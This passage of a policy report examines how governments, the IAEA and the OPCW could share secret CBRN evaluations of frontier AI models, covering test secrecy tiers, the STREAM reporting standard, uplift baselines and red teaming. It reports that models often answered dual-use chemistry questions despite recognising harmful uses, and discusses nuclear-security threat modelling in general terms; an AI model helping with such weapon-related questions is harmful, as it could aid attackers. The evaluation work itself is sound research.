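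NNSA could contribute its judgement in this way without giving Anthropic any weapon designs. But the classifier is a safeguard, so its accuracy is not evidence of how much Claude knows about nuclear weapons. A single accuracy figure also combines missed concerning prompts with false alarms. On 300 prompts, 96% accuracy would mean 12 errors. If half of the prompts were concerning, the classifier might have missed 12 of those 150, or it might have caught them all and wrongly flagged 12 harmless ones. An agency could publish both error rates without revealing any prompts.

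Tests that cover all four hazards involve more of the US government. CAISI, the US centre in the Network, chairs the Testing Risks of AI for National Security (TRAINS) taskforce. NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce* lists the taskforce's first members in November 2024 as the Departments of Defense, Energy (with ten of its national laboratories) and Homeland Security, and the National Institutes of Health. By May 2026 it had participants from more than ten agencies, who work together on benchmarks, risk assessments and red teaming. A weapons chemist and a software engineer can work on the same secret test because one government can give both of them security clearance. NIST describes the taskforce's members and tasks but not the results of its CBRN tests.

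DualChem is a chemistry benchmark that the company Scale AI built with the US centre and released on 28 October 2026. It has 600 questions on subjects with both legitimate and harmful uses, such as molecular design and synthesis. According to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership*, Scale tested about 30 frontier models, which generally answered about 50% of the questions correctly. The best reached about 67%. Models often recognised that a question could have a harmful use and answered it anyway. Scale had expected them to refuse more often when the risk was high and the benefit low, but found no such pattern.

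Scale withholds the questions so that developers cannot train their models on them. Outsiders can therefore learn the test's size and subjects but cannot judge whether a typical question would matter to an attacker. The 67% figure also measures accuracy rather than uplift.

The US centre has become less stable. In 2026 it became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), because the Trump administration now uses "super intelligence" for AI. *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting* (Associated Press, via ABC News, 8 November 2026) describes a centre with no permanent head that has stopped publishing its research. The government hired one director in April and fired him within days, and his replacement resigned a few months later. In August, members of Congress began asking why the centre's public reports on AI systems had stopped. Two unnamed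 former officials said staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. Critics fear political interference, while others think closer contact with the president could bring the centre more money and influence.

The centre has continued some of its work. Besides DualChem, it worked with the National Security Agency and the US cybersecurity agency to write ten voluntary practices for handling incidents during AI training and testing. According to ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices*, these draw partly on the centre's experience of running secure tests of frontier models. Outsiders can read the advice but now see less of the evidence behind it.

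The centre's report on GLM-5.2, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai, is an example of what they are missing. CAISI printed the developer's claims beside its own measurements. Z.ai placed the model's coding ability roughly between those of Claude Opus 4.7 and Claude Opus 4.8, while CAISI judged its overall capabilities to be similar to those of GPT-5.2, from December 2025. Coding ability and overall capability are different, so both statements could be true, but a buyer who had read only Z.ai's would probably have expected more from the model.

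The UK AI Security Institute's annual budget is about eight times the US centre's $10 million, and it tested frontier models as recently as July 2026. An early publication, from May 2024, shows how a government can report on a dangerous subject. The institute put more than 600 private chemistry and biology questions to several models and reported that they answered about as well as people with PhD-level training. It published neither the questions nor the models' names, so policymakers could learn that the capability existed but not which company most needed to respond.

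### Legal limits on sharing

Article I of the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT) applies to the five nuclear-weapon states the treaty recognises: China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States. They may not transfer nuclear weapons to anyone, or "in any way" assist a non-nuclear-weapon state to make or acquire them. The article does not mention information, but detailed help with a weapon's design would clearly be assistance. A grading guide that explained which mistakes would stop a device from working might also count if it reached a non-nuclear-weapon state, though a report that one AI model scored higher than another almost certainly would not.

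An American official would have good reason to refuse to give such a guide to the secretariat of any large international body, because most of the body's members are non-nuclear-weapon states. Those states also have a reason not to ask for it, because Article II of the Non-Proliferation Treaty forbids them to seek or receive help with making nuclear weapons.

American law goes further than the treaty. As the US government reads the Atomic Energy Act of 1954, information about designing or making nuclear weapons is secret from the moment someone creates it, unless the government has declassified it. An AI tester without a security clearance could therefore create secret information by writing a good enough test question. The United States can share such information under a formal agreement, as it has with Britain since 1958, but few other countries have comparable access.

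The treaties on chemical and biological weapons ban all their members from having the weapons. The Chemical Weapons Convention also forbids members to help anyone acquire them, and the Biological Weapons Convention forbids helping any state, group of states or international organisation to do so. But both conventions encourage members to exchange scientific knowledge for peaceful purposes, and journals publish much of the underlying science. Export controls are another obstacle, because many countries require a licence to send abroad the technology for producing certain chemicals or pathogens, and an email can count as an export. These controls generally exempt information that is already public.

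The legal argument for national control is much stronger for nuclear weapon design than for the other hazards. Article I does not cover radiological devices, and radiological planning was the only field in which Amazon found material uplift. Governments may still classify what they know about such devices, but they can reconsider that choice without amending a treaty.

### An arrangement with three levels

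Some parts of a test are more sensitive than others, so secrecy need not rule out coordination. Governments could divide the test material into three levels, according to how much harm its disclosure could do.

| Level | Contents | Who sees them | What an outsider can check | What an outsider must take on trust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open | Definitions, study design, reporting format | Everyone | Whether the design could support the conclusion | That the testers followed the design |
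| Vetted | Threat models, grading criteria | Approved experts from several countries | Who reviewed the material and what they concluded | The experts' reasons |
| Owner only | Questions, answers, records of the test | The organisation that wrote the test | Whether results are complete and consistent | That the questions are correct and relevant |

Parts of this arrangement already exist. Gupta and colleagues published the education required of Amazon's participants, the parts of an attack that each plan had to cover, the scales that graders used, and the minimum of 100 casualties set for the attack scenarios. These details would be of little use to an attacker, but they let outsiders look for weaknesses in the study. For example, readers can find one weakness without seeing any of the plans. One group wrote plans without the model on the first day and revised them with its help on the second.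 No group revised its plans without the model, so any improvement could have come partly from the extra day's work.

Fewer people should see the threat models and grading criteria. Approved experts could study them in a secure room, then state publicly whether the scenario covered the hardest steps and whether two countries' graders followed similar rules. Other people would have to trust that the experts had enough time and felt free to object. Publishing any disagreement would help. Reporting that four of five reviewers considered a threat model adequate is more informative than reporting simple approval, and reveals nothing about the weapon.

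Choosing the experts would be difficult. Britain and the United States could agree on a list fairly quickly, but a group from only those two countries would do little to reassure China or India. If every country could send someone, the material would be hard to keep secret. For nuclear weapon design, Article I might limit the group to people from nuclear-weapon states, although experts from other states could still review the general method and the statistics.

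Each government would keep its own test questions, run the test itself and report only the results. A developer could give several governments access to the same model, and each would test it with its own questions. This would also limit the damage from a leak, because someone who stole one government's questions would not have the others'.

SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation that tests models for developers before release, publishes results that compare models with human experts. It also publishes independence and transparency rules for its own work, which build on a standard from the AI Evaluator Forum. One of its reports shows why test owners need a common format. After correcting for refusals, SecureBio found that a pre-release model outperformed all but two other models on tests of human pathology and molecular biology. Those two, Claude Opus 4 and GPT-5.4, refused 35% to 90% of the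 questions but scored higher on the ones they answered.

If a model refuses 90 of 100 questions and answers eight of the remaining ten correctly, its owner could report a score of 8% or 80%. The ten questions it answered may not be typical. A common format would therefore have to include the number of refusals.

Owners could also make secret tests easier to compare by giving them to a well-known model and a group of human experts. In a hypothetical example, two countries test the same new model with different questions.

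| | Country A's test | Country B's test |
|---|---|---|
| Human experts | 55% | 30% |
| Well-known open model | 40% | 22% |
| New model | 62% | 41% |

The difference in the last row does not mean that the countries disagreed about the new model. The other rows show that both found it better than their experts and much better than a model that anyone can download. Either Country B's test was harder or its experts were weaker. To rule out weaker experts, both countries would have to describe how they chose them, which they could do openly.

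A developer could check a test owner's consistency by submitting the same model twice under different names. With 100 questions, two scores near 50% would rarely differ by more than about 14 percentage points by chance. A larger difference would suggest a mistake or a change in the testing conditions. This check would not detect a grader who was equally lenient both times.

If a secret chemistry test contained a wrong answer, only its owner could find the error. In the Network's third exercise, testers found broken tasks in a hacking benchmark because they could read the tasks and the agents' attempts. Vetted experts could reduce the risk of undetected errors in a secret test by checking a random sample of its questions, provided that the owner let someone else choose the sample.

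### What STREAM requires and how companies' reports scored

STREAM is a detailed proposal for the reporting format. Researchers from METR, SecureBio, Stanford and the research organisation GovAI, among others, wrote it in consultation with 23 experts from governments, universities, civil society and AI companies. The first version has 28 criteria in six categories and covers benchmark tests of chemical and biological capabilities, but not uplift studies or red teaming.

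| Category | What a developer should report |
|---|---|
| Threat relevance | The threat model, what different scores would mean, and a sample question with an answer |
| Construction and grading | The number and type of questions, how graders worked, and how often they agreed |
| Elicitation (drawing out a model's abilities) | The exact model version, active safeguards, and prompting methods |
| Performance | Typical or best scores, uncertainty, number of runs, and results under other conditions |
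| Baseline | How people performed and how the testers recruited them, or why no human comparison was possible |
| Interpretation | The overall conclusion, what evidence would have changed it, and any notable disagreement |

A report earns one point for each criterion it satisfies and half a point for partial compliance. The criteria mostly concern details that a tester already has, and McCaslin and colleagues found that a few sentences are often enough. In their invented example of a threshold, a score below 60%, the level of science undergraduates, counts as strong evidence that a model lacks expert troubleshooting skills, while a higher score would only lead to more testing. A foreign official could understand and criticise this rule without reading any of the questions.

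STREAM also lets a developer black out the sensitive parts of a sample question, as long as readers can still see how complex the task is. In one example, McCaslin and colleagues remove the name of the pathogen and the laboratory steps but keep the question's structure and its difficulty compared with the rest of the test. A developer that cannot publish a detail can show it to an independent body, such as a government AI institute, and loses no points for the omission if the report includes that body's statement.

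Company reports published before STREAM met only some of its criteria. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025) examined three reports from spring 2025 that were among the most detailed at the time. The table shows how many criteria each report at least partly met for its best-documented test.

| Model | Developer | Criteria at least partly met |
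|---|---|---|
| o3 | OpenAI | 11 of 20 |
| Claude Opus 4 | Anthropic | 11 of 23 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Google DeepMind | 5 of 19 |

The totals differ because some criteria did not apply to every test. When Reed and colleagues combined the best example of each practice from any of the reports, the combination met 16 of 23 criteria at least partly, including eight fully. No report met the other seven. None included a sample question, fully described how testers drew out the model's abilities, or specified concrete evidence that would have disproved the company's conclusion.

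Some omissions made the results hard to interpret. OpenAI reported that o3 and its older model o1 both scored 59% on a virology test in which models choose one correct answer. SecureBio later tested both models on a harder version that required them to find every correct answer, and o3 scored 44% while o1 scored 35%. A reader of OpenAI's report could have concluded that o3 was no better than o1 at virology, but the easier version may have been unable to show the difference.

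Google DeepMind compared Gemini 2.5 Pro with its earlier models but not with people. Reed and colleagues added published expert scores and found that Gemini outperformed the experts on three of six tests and plausibly matched them on the other three. The comparison is imperfect because the experts took a harder version of the virology test. Anthropic's report described a private set of 33 questions about biological weapons so briefly that readers could not tell whether the questions tested memory or planning.

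Google DeepMind could have included the human scores without revealing any secret, because other researchers had already published them. OpenAI could likewise have explained how format affected its virology results. Secrecy better explains the missing sample questions, although redaction would have solved much of that problem. Companies could therefore close much of the gap between their reports without any government declassifying anything.

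The scores have limits. All three scorers helped to write STREAM, and although they gave the companies a chance to object, they acknowledge that others could reasonably disagree with some of their judgements. The scored reports are also old, and Reed and colleagues have the impression that reporting has become more detailed over time. STREAM measures only how tests are reported, so a badly designed test could score highly if its developer described it fully.

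### Countries that cannot inspect the results

Most countries have no weapons programme and few specialists who could review a secret test. Under national control, they would have to accept other governments' results for AI models that their own citizens use. If American government testers declared an American company's model safe, other governments would know that the US government had an interest in the company's success. NIST lists maintaining American leadership in AI among the aims of TRAINS, which also examines conventional military capabilities. Foreign officials might suspect that TRAINS was looking for useful abilities as well as dangerous ones.

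Changes at the US centre make this objection stronger. STREAM relies on independent bodies to vouch for details that a developer cannot publish, and foreign readers may trust a statement less if it comes from a centre that reports informally to the White House. Some critics worry that officials could alter or tone down the centre's findings to suit the AI industry. Even if officials left the findings alone, foreign readers would find that hard to confirm, especially while the centre publishes no reports.

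Supporters of national control can reply that countries often rely on safety checks they did not carry out. For example, regulators around the world relied heavily on the American certification of the Boeing 737 MAX. But after the aircraft's second fatal crash, in March 2019, China and the European Union grounded it before the United States did. The EU's regulator had qualified engineers and could get technical information from Boeing, so it was able to carry out its own review before letting the aircraft fly again. A country without CBRN specialists or early access to AI models could not check another government's tests in this way.

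Test results from several governments would be easier to trust than results from one. If American and Chinese testers each used their own secret questions and both found that a model exceeded expert performance, other governments would have good reason to believe them, because the two countries have little incentive to protect each other's companies. The testers would not have to share any questions, but a company would have to let a rival government's testers use its model, which the US government might well forbid.

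Governments without weapons programmes could also nominate some of the vetted experts. This would work best for chemistry and biology, where many countries have qualified scientists and the treaties treat all members alike. For nuclear weapon design, an expert from Kenya might have no lawful way to see the grading guide, even if other governments had vetted her carefully, and Kenya would then have to rely on someone else to read it.

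## What the IAEA could contribute on nuclear and radiological risk

A country without nuclear weapons could turn to the IAEA for help in judging some AI tests. The agency specialises in nuclear material and the facilities that hold it, and rarely deals with weapon design. Its usefulness therefore depends on how much of the nuclear risk evaluators can test without discussing the weapons themselves. After nuclear security experts met AI developers in 2025, the organisers concluded that significant progress was possible without such discussion.

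### Safeguards, security guidance and incident records

The IAEA's best-known work is safeguards, its checks on whether states use nuclear material only for peaceful purposes. Inspectors measure material, review surveillance footage and compare what they find with a government's declarations. They look for diversion by governments, so their work is of little help in assessing what a thief or saboteur could do with an AI model. Much of what they learn is also confidential.

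Nuclear security covers theft, sabotage and other deliberate criminal acts involving nuclear or other radioactive material. Nilsson (2025), who ran the IAEA's nuclear security office for nine years, writes in *Artificial Intelligence, Nuclear Security, and the International Legal Framework* that it is solely a national responsibility. The IAEA supports governments with guidance, training and peer reviews, but each government decides how to protect its own facilities.

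Many governments use a "design basis threat", which describes the attackers whom a facility's security must be able to stop, including their likely numbers, skills and equipment. It is close to what AI evaluators call a threat model. Governments normally keep these documents secret, but the IAEA could teach evaluators how to write one without revealing any country's version.

The IAEA also runs the Incident and Trafficking Database, to which states voluntarily report lost, stolen or smuggled material. They have reported more than 4,000 incidents since 1993. Analysts could use these records to check whether a test scenario, such as Amazon's scenario of a smuggler with $75,000, resembles real cases. The records can't supply a baseline success rate, because undetected smuggling doesn't appear in them.

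Weapon design is largely outside the IAEA's role. When the agency checked in 1993 that South Africa had dismantled its bombs, it had to add nuclear weapons experts to its inspection team. Tests of whether a model can explain how a nuclear weapon works would therefore stay with national bodies such as the US National Nuclear Security Administration.

| Danger | What the IAEA does | How it could help AI evaluators |
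|---|---|---|
| A state diverts nuclear material | Inspects facilities and checks declarations | Little direct help, since most details are confidential |
| Someone steals nuclear material or sabotages a facility | Publishes guidance, trains staff, reviews security on request | Realistic threat models and advice on grading |
| Someone misuses a radioactive source | Maintains a voluntary code, records incidents | Categories of source, past cases, evidence of harm |
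| Someone designs a nuclear weapon | Very little | Almost none |

### Nuclear material as the scarce step

The 2025 discussions brought together two groups that had previously had little contact. The Vienna Center for Disarmament and Non-Proliferation (VCDNP), a research organisation, and the Frontier Model Forum, the AI developers' industry body, held virtual meetings in July and October and consulted experts separately. Lackner and Kara (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Security Governance*, list the questions they asked:

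- Which AI capabilities would most help someone planning to steal nuclear material or sabotage a facility?
- What does a nuclear security assessment need that assessments of other infrastructure or of cybersecurity do not?
- Which protective measures would work best, and who could put them in place?

Their report argues that a modern nuclear weapon is probably beyond any group without a state's resources. Such a group might manage a crude device using public information, but the main obstacle would be getting the material, which governments keep behind guards and barriers. Evaluators can ask whether an AI model would help someone overcome a facility's security, and they don't have to discuss the device.

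This result helps international testing because it avoids most of the secrets covered by Article I of the Non-Proliferation Treaty, but it applies only to non-state groups. A government that already has nuclear material does not face the same obstacle, and a model might help it in other ways. The IAEA's *Artificial Intelligence for Nuclear Verification*, the report of a 2025 workshop, notes that AI may be used in producing nuclear material, including in enrichment and reprocessing, uses that a test of facility security would miss.

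Lackner and Kara divide an attack into choosing a target, planning and execution. The experts generally expected AI models to help most with the first two, by drawing conclusions from large numbers of public documents such as licence applications and environmental assessments. An attacker would probably still need physical access at the best-protected sites.

They disagreed on how much recent models add. Some pointed out that earlier data tools could also sift large amounts of information quickly, so the newest models might offer little new. Evaluators would therefore need to include these tools in the baseline alongside internet search.

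Thresholds also depend on how nuclear facilities are secured. Facilities rely on "defence in depth", meaning an attacker has to get past several independent barriers. Suppose there are four, and an unaided attacker has a 10% chance of passing each. The chance of passing all four is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1, or 1 in 10,000. If a model raised each chance to 20%, the overall chance would rise to 16 in 10,000. The attacker would be sixteen times as likely to succeed, even though the chance of passing each barrier had risen by only ten percentage points, well below the 25 points that the Berkeley researchers proposed as intolerable.

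The calculation depends on the barriers being independent. If one weakness gave an attacker the same 10% chance of passing two of them together, the overall chance of success for an unaided attacker would already be 1 in 1,000. AI testers would need people who know how real facilities work to tell them which case applies.

Evaluators need a definition of serious harm even if their estimates are good. For theft, they could use Category I, the most sensitive class of nuclear material in an international convention on physical protection. For sabotage, the IAEA's glossary says that each state decides what counts as "unacceptable radiological consequences", so governments could set different thresholds.

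### A test with an invented facility

The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI and Nuclear Security* (2026) includes shared evaluations that use no sensitive or classified information in its list of possible next steps. It says these are difficult to design because, without realistic information about threats and weaknesses, developers struggle to identify routes to harm, write useful tests or decide which results should worry them.

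If testers used a real facility, the model could also reveal a genuine weakness by combining public documents that might each be harmless alone, and the testers would then have a dangerous record to protect. An invented facility avoids this. Nuclear specialists could write the kinds of documents that an operator normally publishes and plant weaknesses in them, and testers could count how many the participants found.

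Such a test could also help settle the experts' disagreement. In a hypothetical result, people find an average of four of 20 planted weaknesses with ordinary search tools, nine with an older data-analysis program, and eleven with a new AI model. The model therefore helps people find seven more weaknesses than search does, but only two more than the older program.

The IAEA has some relevant experience. Its *Improving Computer Security Anomaly Detection Techniques Through Coordinated Research Projects* describes how researchers in a project launched in 2016 used a simulator to generate a data repository for work on detecting cyberattacks. An AI evaluation would need different materials, mainly documents, but countries would share an artificial system in a similar way.

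An invented facility is a limited test because its designers decide what there is to find. If they planted only obvious faults, every group might do well and the test would underestimate the difference between tools. Real records are also longer, messier and more contradictory than invented ones. Finding a weakness on paper is far from exploiting it, so a high score would justify examining the model more closely before anyone concluded that it made theft likely.

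### Who should reduce the risk

Lackner and Kara conclude that realistic scenarios need both AI developers and nuclear security experts, that the two communities must share responsibility for reducing the risk, and that the nuclear side will have to carry a disproportionate share of that responsibility. The last conclusion suits AI companies, whose industry body paid for the workshops. VCDNP's *Frontier AI and Nuclear Security* (2025) records that Kara also works for the Frontier Model Forum, but describes itself as independent research.

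The reasoning for improving security at facilities is still fairly persuasive. Anyone who downloads an open-weight model can disable its safeguards, and some developers may never add adequate ones. Facilities also differ so much, and keep so much secret, that a developer could not block every harmful use. Better security at a facility protects it whichever model an attacker uses.

The Frontier Model Forum goes further and suggests that it may be more appropriate to focus on testing and strengthening facilities than on testing AI capabilities. Testing a power station would show its operator where to improve, but a developer deciding whether to release a model would still need to know how much the model helps an attacker. That information would also help operators decide what to prepare for.

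The report makes two recommendations. The first is to set up regular, informal meetings between the communities, possibly organised by civil society groups, at which people could share sensitive information without anyone attributing it to them. The second is to update nuclear security as models change, with attention to five areas:

- control of data
- combined analysis of physical, safety and computer systems
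- cybersecurity
- supply chains
- deception of staff

Informal meetings are a sensible way to begin because few people know both fields. But they would not produce a common evaluation method unless the participants also wrote down something that outsiders could examine.

A shared vocabulary might be a useful place to start. At a public panel in December 2025, which included an IAEA information security official and an INTERPOL analyst, speakers called for a common lexicon. Nuclear specialists use "safety" for preventing accidents and "security" for stopping deliberate acts, while AI researchers often use "safety" for both. The IAEA uses "safeguards" to mean inspections of states, but AI companies use it to mean protections against misuse, so an agreement to "test safeguards" could describe two different jobs.

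### The IAEA's own work on AI

None of the IAEA's published AI projects tests general-purpose models for misuse. In a 2023 article, the agency warned that malicious actors might use AI to launch more advanced attacks on nuclear and radiological facilities, but its main activities since then have concerned other subjects.

| Activity | Date | Subject |
|---|---|---|
| Safeguards workshop | January 2025 | AI tools for inspectors and analysts |
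| Research project J02024 | Approved April 2025 | Computer security of AI used in nuclear facilities |
| Technical meeting | October 2025 | Uses of AI in nuclear security |
| Symposium | December 2025 | Nuclear power for data centres, AI in the nuclear industry |

The safeguards workshop brought 30 outside experts to Vienna. The IAEA already uses AI to find relevant public information and review surveillance footage, but participants agreed that AI could not replace inspectors or recommend conclusions about a state. They suggested that the agency develop internal benchmarks for satellite image analysis, to check that models work under the conditions inspectors face. Building these would give IAEA staff practical experience in evaluating AI. But the benchmarks would measure how well a model recognises objects in images, not whether a chatbot could help someone steal nuclear or radioactive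 material.

The research project is closer to security. IAEA's *Enhancing Computer Security of Artificial Intelligence Applications for Nuclear Technologies* describes plans to identify weaknesses in AI systems that operators install, such as manipulated training data, and to develop ways to protect them. The plans also include "shared evaluation frameworks". The project deals with attacks on a facility's AI system, whereas misuse tests deal with attackers who use AI against the facility. Digital Watch's *IAEA launches initiative to protect AI in nuclear facilities* reports that research organisations in all member states could apply until 30 November 2025. The project could be a convenient place to add misuse tests later if members wanted them, since it will already connect nuclear laboratories with AI specialists.

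The symposium was the IAEA's first on AI and opened the day after the panel in Vienna. Nuclear Engineering International reported that representatives of 252 organisations registered, including 29 regulators and 13 AI and technology companies. Much of the symposium was about electricity. Director General Rafael Grossi described a "structural alliance" in which nuclear power would supply AI data centres. He also listed ways AI already helps with reactor design, maintenance and safeguards.

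The IAEA does not appear to have announced any misuse tests in 2026. Grossi described AI as a source of electricity demand when he presented the agency's annual report to the UN General Assembly in October 2026, according to Báo Quảng Ninh's *IAEA dự báo điện hạt nhân toàn cầu có thể tăng*, a Vietnamese news report.

The IAEA could face a conflict of interest if its specialists reviewed AI companies' models. Its statute directs it to promote nuclear energy, and technology companies are now among the most promising buyers. The agency would need to keep the reviewers separate from the staff who promote nuclear power.

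### Radioactive sources

Hospitals, factories and laboratories use radioactive sources for treatment, measurement and research. Many are kept under much lighter security than weapons-usable material, so evaluators cannot assume that access is the main obstacle for every kind of source.

The Vienna report covered sabotage that would release radiation from a nuclear facility. To keep its scope narrow, it left out buildings that hold high-activity sources, although it says the same security concern applies to them. The omission is significant because Amazon's tests found material uplift only for radiological plans. Frontier Model Forum's *AI-Nuclear Workstream* also covers radiological threats, so later work may fill the gap.

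The IAEA can contribute more on radiological risk than on weapon design. It ranks radioactive sources in five categories by how dangerous they could be to people, and many governments have made a political commitment to follow its code of conduct on the safety and security of these sources. Evaluators could use the categories to make scenarios comparable. If one company's scenario involved a Category 1 source and another's a Category 4 source, their results might differ because of the sources rather than the AI models.

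Past accidents can also help experts estimate harm. In 1987, people in Goiânia, Brazil, dismantled an abandoned radiotherapy machine without knowing what it contained. Four died, about 250 were contaminated, and the authorities had to check more than 100,000 people. The IAEA published a detailed study of the accident. An evaluation that counted only deaths would have missed most of the disruption. Amazon's minimum of 100 casualties might also fit a radiological scenario poorly, depending on which injuries graders included.

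The IAEA knows less about the people who might carry out an attack. INTERPOL has a unit for preventing radiological and nuclear terrorism, and national police forces investigate individual cases. A radiological evaluation would probably need INTERPOL and the police to describe the attacker, and the IAEA to describe the source and its likely effects.

### Mandate, consent and resources

The IAEA is well suited to work on facilities, materials and guidance. It could review threat models, help write documents for a fictional facility and train graders. Its peer reviews of nuclear security also offer a practical format. A government invites a team of foreign specialists, chooses what to show them and decides whether to publish their report. An AI company or testing institute could invite reviewers on similar terms.

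Even this would need political support. Member states set priorities for the IAEA's staff partly through resolutions at its annual General Conference. In September 2026 the conference adopted none of its five usual resolutions, which include one on nuclear security, according to РИА Новости's *Генконференция МАГАТЭ в этом году не приняла ни одной из пяти резолюций* (2026). The Russian state news agency relied on Russia's diplomatic mission in Vienna, so its account needs some caution. If it is accurate, members that could not agree on routine resolutions would find it hard to approve a new task involving American and Chinese AI companies.

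The agency also depends on consent. It has had no access to key nuclear facilities in Iran since June 2025. Al-Monitor (2026) reports that the IAEA's board voted in September 2026 to refer Iran to the UN Security Council, with 23 votes in favour, three against and eight abstentions. Russia and China voted against the referral. The IAEA could not carry out its inspections in Iran even though they rest on a binding legal agreement, and it has no agreement that entitles it to examine an AI company's unreleased model.

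The IAEA's guidance takes time to revise. *Balancing Innovation and Nuclear Security for AI and IoT Technologies* (Lackner and Zarka, 2026), a review of AI and connected devices in nuclear facilities, recommends three IAEA publications on computer and information security. Two are from 2021, and the third, on protecting sensitive nuclear information, is from 2015. Much of the advice in these publications still applies, but the 2015 guide appeared long before anyone could ask a chatbot to combine thousands of public documents. The review finds that international guidance often lags behind technology and that operators' demand for it is growing quickly. The IAEA could respond faster by publishing short technical notes on AI while its committees revise the main guides.

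Money and staff also limit what the IAEA could do. It pays for much of its nuclear security work with voluntary contributions, and even the three-day safeguards workshop relied on funding from Australia, France, Germany, Switzerland and the United Kingdom. A few interested governments could fund an AI project this way without persuading every member to raise the regular budget. But those governments would also have more influence over which models and countries the project examined, which could make the results less convincing to everyone else.

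## What the OPCW could contribute on chemical risk

Testing AI systems for chemical risks raises fewer legal problems than testing them on nuclear weapon design, so an international agency could do more of this work. The OPCW has chemists, inspectors who train with real chemical agents, and a group of outside laboratories whose accuracy it checks regularly, but it has far less experience with AI.

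### What the working group recommended

In January 2025, a temporary working group on AI started under the OPCW's Scientific Advisory Board, which advises the organisation's Director-General. The group had 15 members from 14 states and a one-year mandate. Its final report, OPCW's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), draws on three full meetings and 26 presentations and makes 16 recommendations.

Two of the group's three meetings took place in the Netherlands. The other was in Shanghai in June 2025, at a centre for AI cooperation between China and the other BRICS countries, according to the OPCW's *Summary of the Second Meeting* (2025). The European Union and the United States helped fund the group's work. China does not belong to the Network, so the OPCW can bring together experts who would not meet through it.

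The members came mostly from universities and companies, including Google DeepMind and Chemical.AI, which sells software for planning chemical synthesis. None of the members or invited speakers came from the Network's testing institutes. This may be one reason the report has little on testing general-purpose models.

Half of the recommendations concern the OPCW's own use of AI, for example to process governments' declarations, identify chemicals and train inspectors. The others cover monitoring, outreach and support for member states. Four of these are relevant to evaluation, although the group did not write them for that purpose.

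| Subject | What the OPCW would do | Possible use in evaluations |
|---|---|---|
| Automated laboratories | Monitor them, assess them and run exercises | Find out which practical steps still need a skilled person |
| Vendors of synthesis software | Keep a list and make vendors aware of the risks | Decide which tools belong in the baseline |
| AI developers, chemists and publishers | Build partnerships | Find specialists to review threat models |
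| Signs of misuse | Draw up a list, possibly in workshops with member states | Write realistic scenarios and test monitoring systems |

Automated laboratories could remove the need to carry out experiments by hand, a step that now stops most people. In a "cloud laboratory", customers send instructions over the internet and robots carry out the experiment. A "self-driving laboratory" also uses AI to choose the next experiment. The OPCW cites a RAND paper that identified 15 organisations running cloud laboratories.

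In the earlier example, a novice had to complete three steps with chances of success of 0.5, 0.4 and 0.01, and perfect help from an AI model with the first two raised the overall chance from 0.2% to 1%. Suppose the third step is laboratory work, and an automated laboratory raises its chance of success to 0.5. The novice's overall chance is now 10% without the model and 50% with the same help. The model still multiplies the chance by five, but the increase is now 40 percentage points instead of 0.8. A reassuring test result could therefore become worrying without any change in the model.

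A real cloud laboratory might refuse the order, since its staff can see what customers ask for. Evaluators would need to know how good this screening is, and the technical assessments the working group recommends could help them find out.

The list of software vendors could improve baselines. Many of these companies offer "retrosynthesis" tools, which work backwards from a target molecule to simpler ingredients. Some don't check who their users are, and people can run open-source versions on their own computers. If a free program already suggests a workable route, an AI model that suggests the same one adds little, though it might still help a novice who could not use the program alone. A chemical evaluation could therefore compare three groups: people with internet search, people with search and a synthesis program, and people with both and the AI model.

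Specialised software can also be dangerous by itself. In *Dual Use of Artificial-Intelligence-Powered Drug Discovery* (2022), Urbina and colleagues changed the settings of a commercial drug-discovery model, which then proposed tens of thousands of molecules that it predicted to be very toxic, including some that resembled known chemical weapons. These predictions do not show that anyone could make the molecules, or that they would be as toxic as predicted. Still, testing only chatbots would miss this kind of tool.

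The proposed signs of misuse include unusual patterns of queries on synthesis platforms, anonymous access for sensitive queries, and rapid work on new precursors (ingredients for making other chemicals). Such signs can produce many false alarms because so few users intend harm. Suppose a platform has 100,000 users, ten of whom want to make a weapon. A rule that flags nine of those ten and only 1% of the others would flag about 1,000 honest users, so fewer than one in 100 flagged users would be dangerous. The OPCW and its members would have to test these signs on real or simulated user records before authorities relied on them.

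None of the 16 recommendations sets up tests of frontier models for misuse. The closest passage in the report suggests that vendors of synthesis software might run their own "red-flag" tests before release to find out whether a tool could substantially help with serious misuse. The group took this idea from a proposal about biological AI models.

The group also recommends that OPCW staff do something close to this kind of testing, by exploring AI tools that map the chemicals around known chemical weapons and predict new ways of making them, particularly from ingredients that the Convention does not list. Staff would learn what such tools can do and could prepare detection methods in advance. But a list of unmonitored routes to a nerve agent would be a serious information hazard in an organisation with 193 member states. The OPCW already keeps sensitive data on computers with no outside connection,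 but it would also need strict rules on which governments could see the results.

### What has happened to the recommendations

The working group could only advise. Under the group's terms of reference, the Scientific Advisory Board considers the findings and the Director-General receives the recommendations. The Board was due to discuss the group's work at its session of 5 to 8 May 2026, according to the OPCW's *Summary of the Third Meeting* (2025).

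The Director-General normally answers the Board in writing. In his June reply to its April 2025 session, he wrote that emerging technologies need "close and continuous examination" (OPCW, 2025). Neither he nor the Board appears to have published a response to the AI report, so it is unclear which recommendations the OPCW will adopt.

Some governments have responded to the report. Germany welcomed it at a March meeting of the OPCW's Executive Council (Korczynski, 2026, *Statement of Dr. Nikolaus J. Korczynski*). Germany also welcomed a new post of AI Advisor, so the OPCW had begun to hire for this work by the time its members discussed the report.

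### Whether biological tests stand in for chemical ones

Some commentators say that AI companies test biological risk and assume the result also covers chemistry. *Mind the Chemical Gap*, a commentary by osint4cbrne, attributes this criticism to the OPCW and calls the working group's report the first acknowledgement of the problem "at treaty level". The report does not contain this criticism. The commentary's notes credit it to a "Biosecurity Handbook" from November 2025, about four months before the date that CBW Events' *OPCW institutional documents* gives for the OPCW report.

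The criticism could still be correct, and developers' safety policies partly support it. Anthropic's CB-1 and CB-2 thresholds each cover both chemical and biological weapons. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework also puts the two in one category, and osint4cbrne reports, without quoting a supporting passage, that the company uses biological evaluations as the indicator for its higher thresholds. The Berkeley researchers found that Google's CBRN thresholds in early 2025 all referred to biological attacks.

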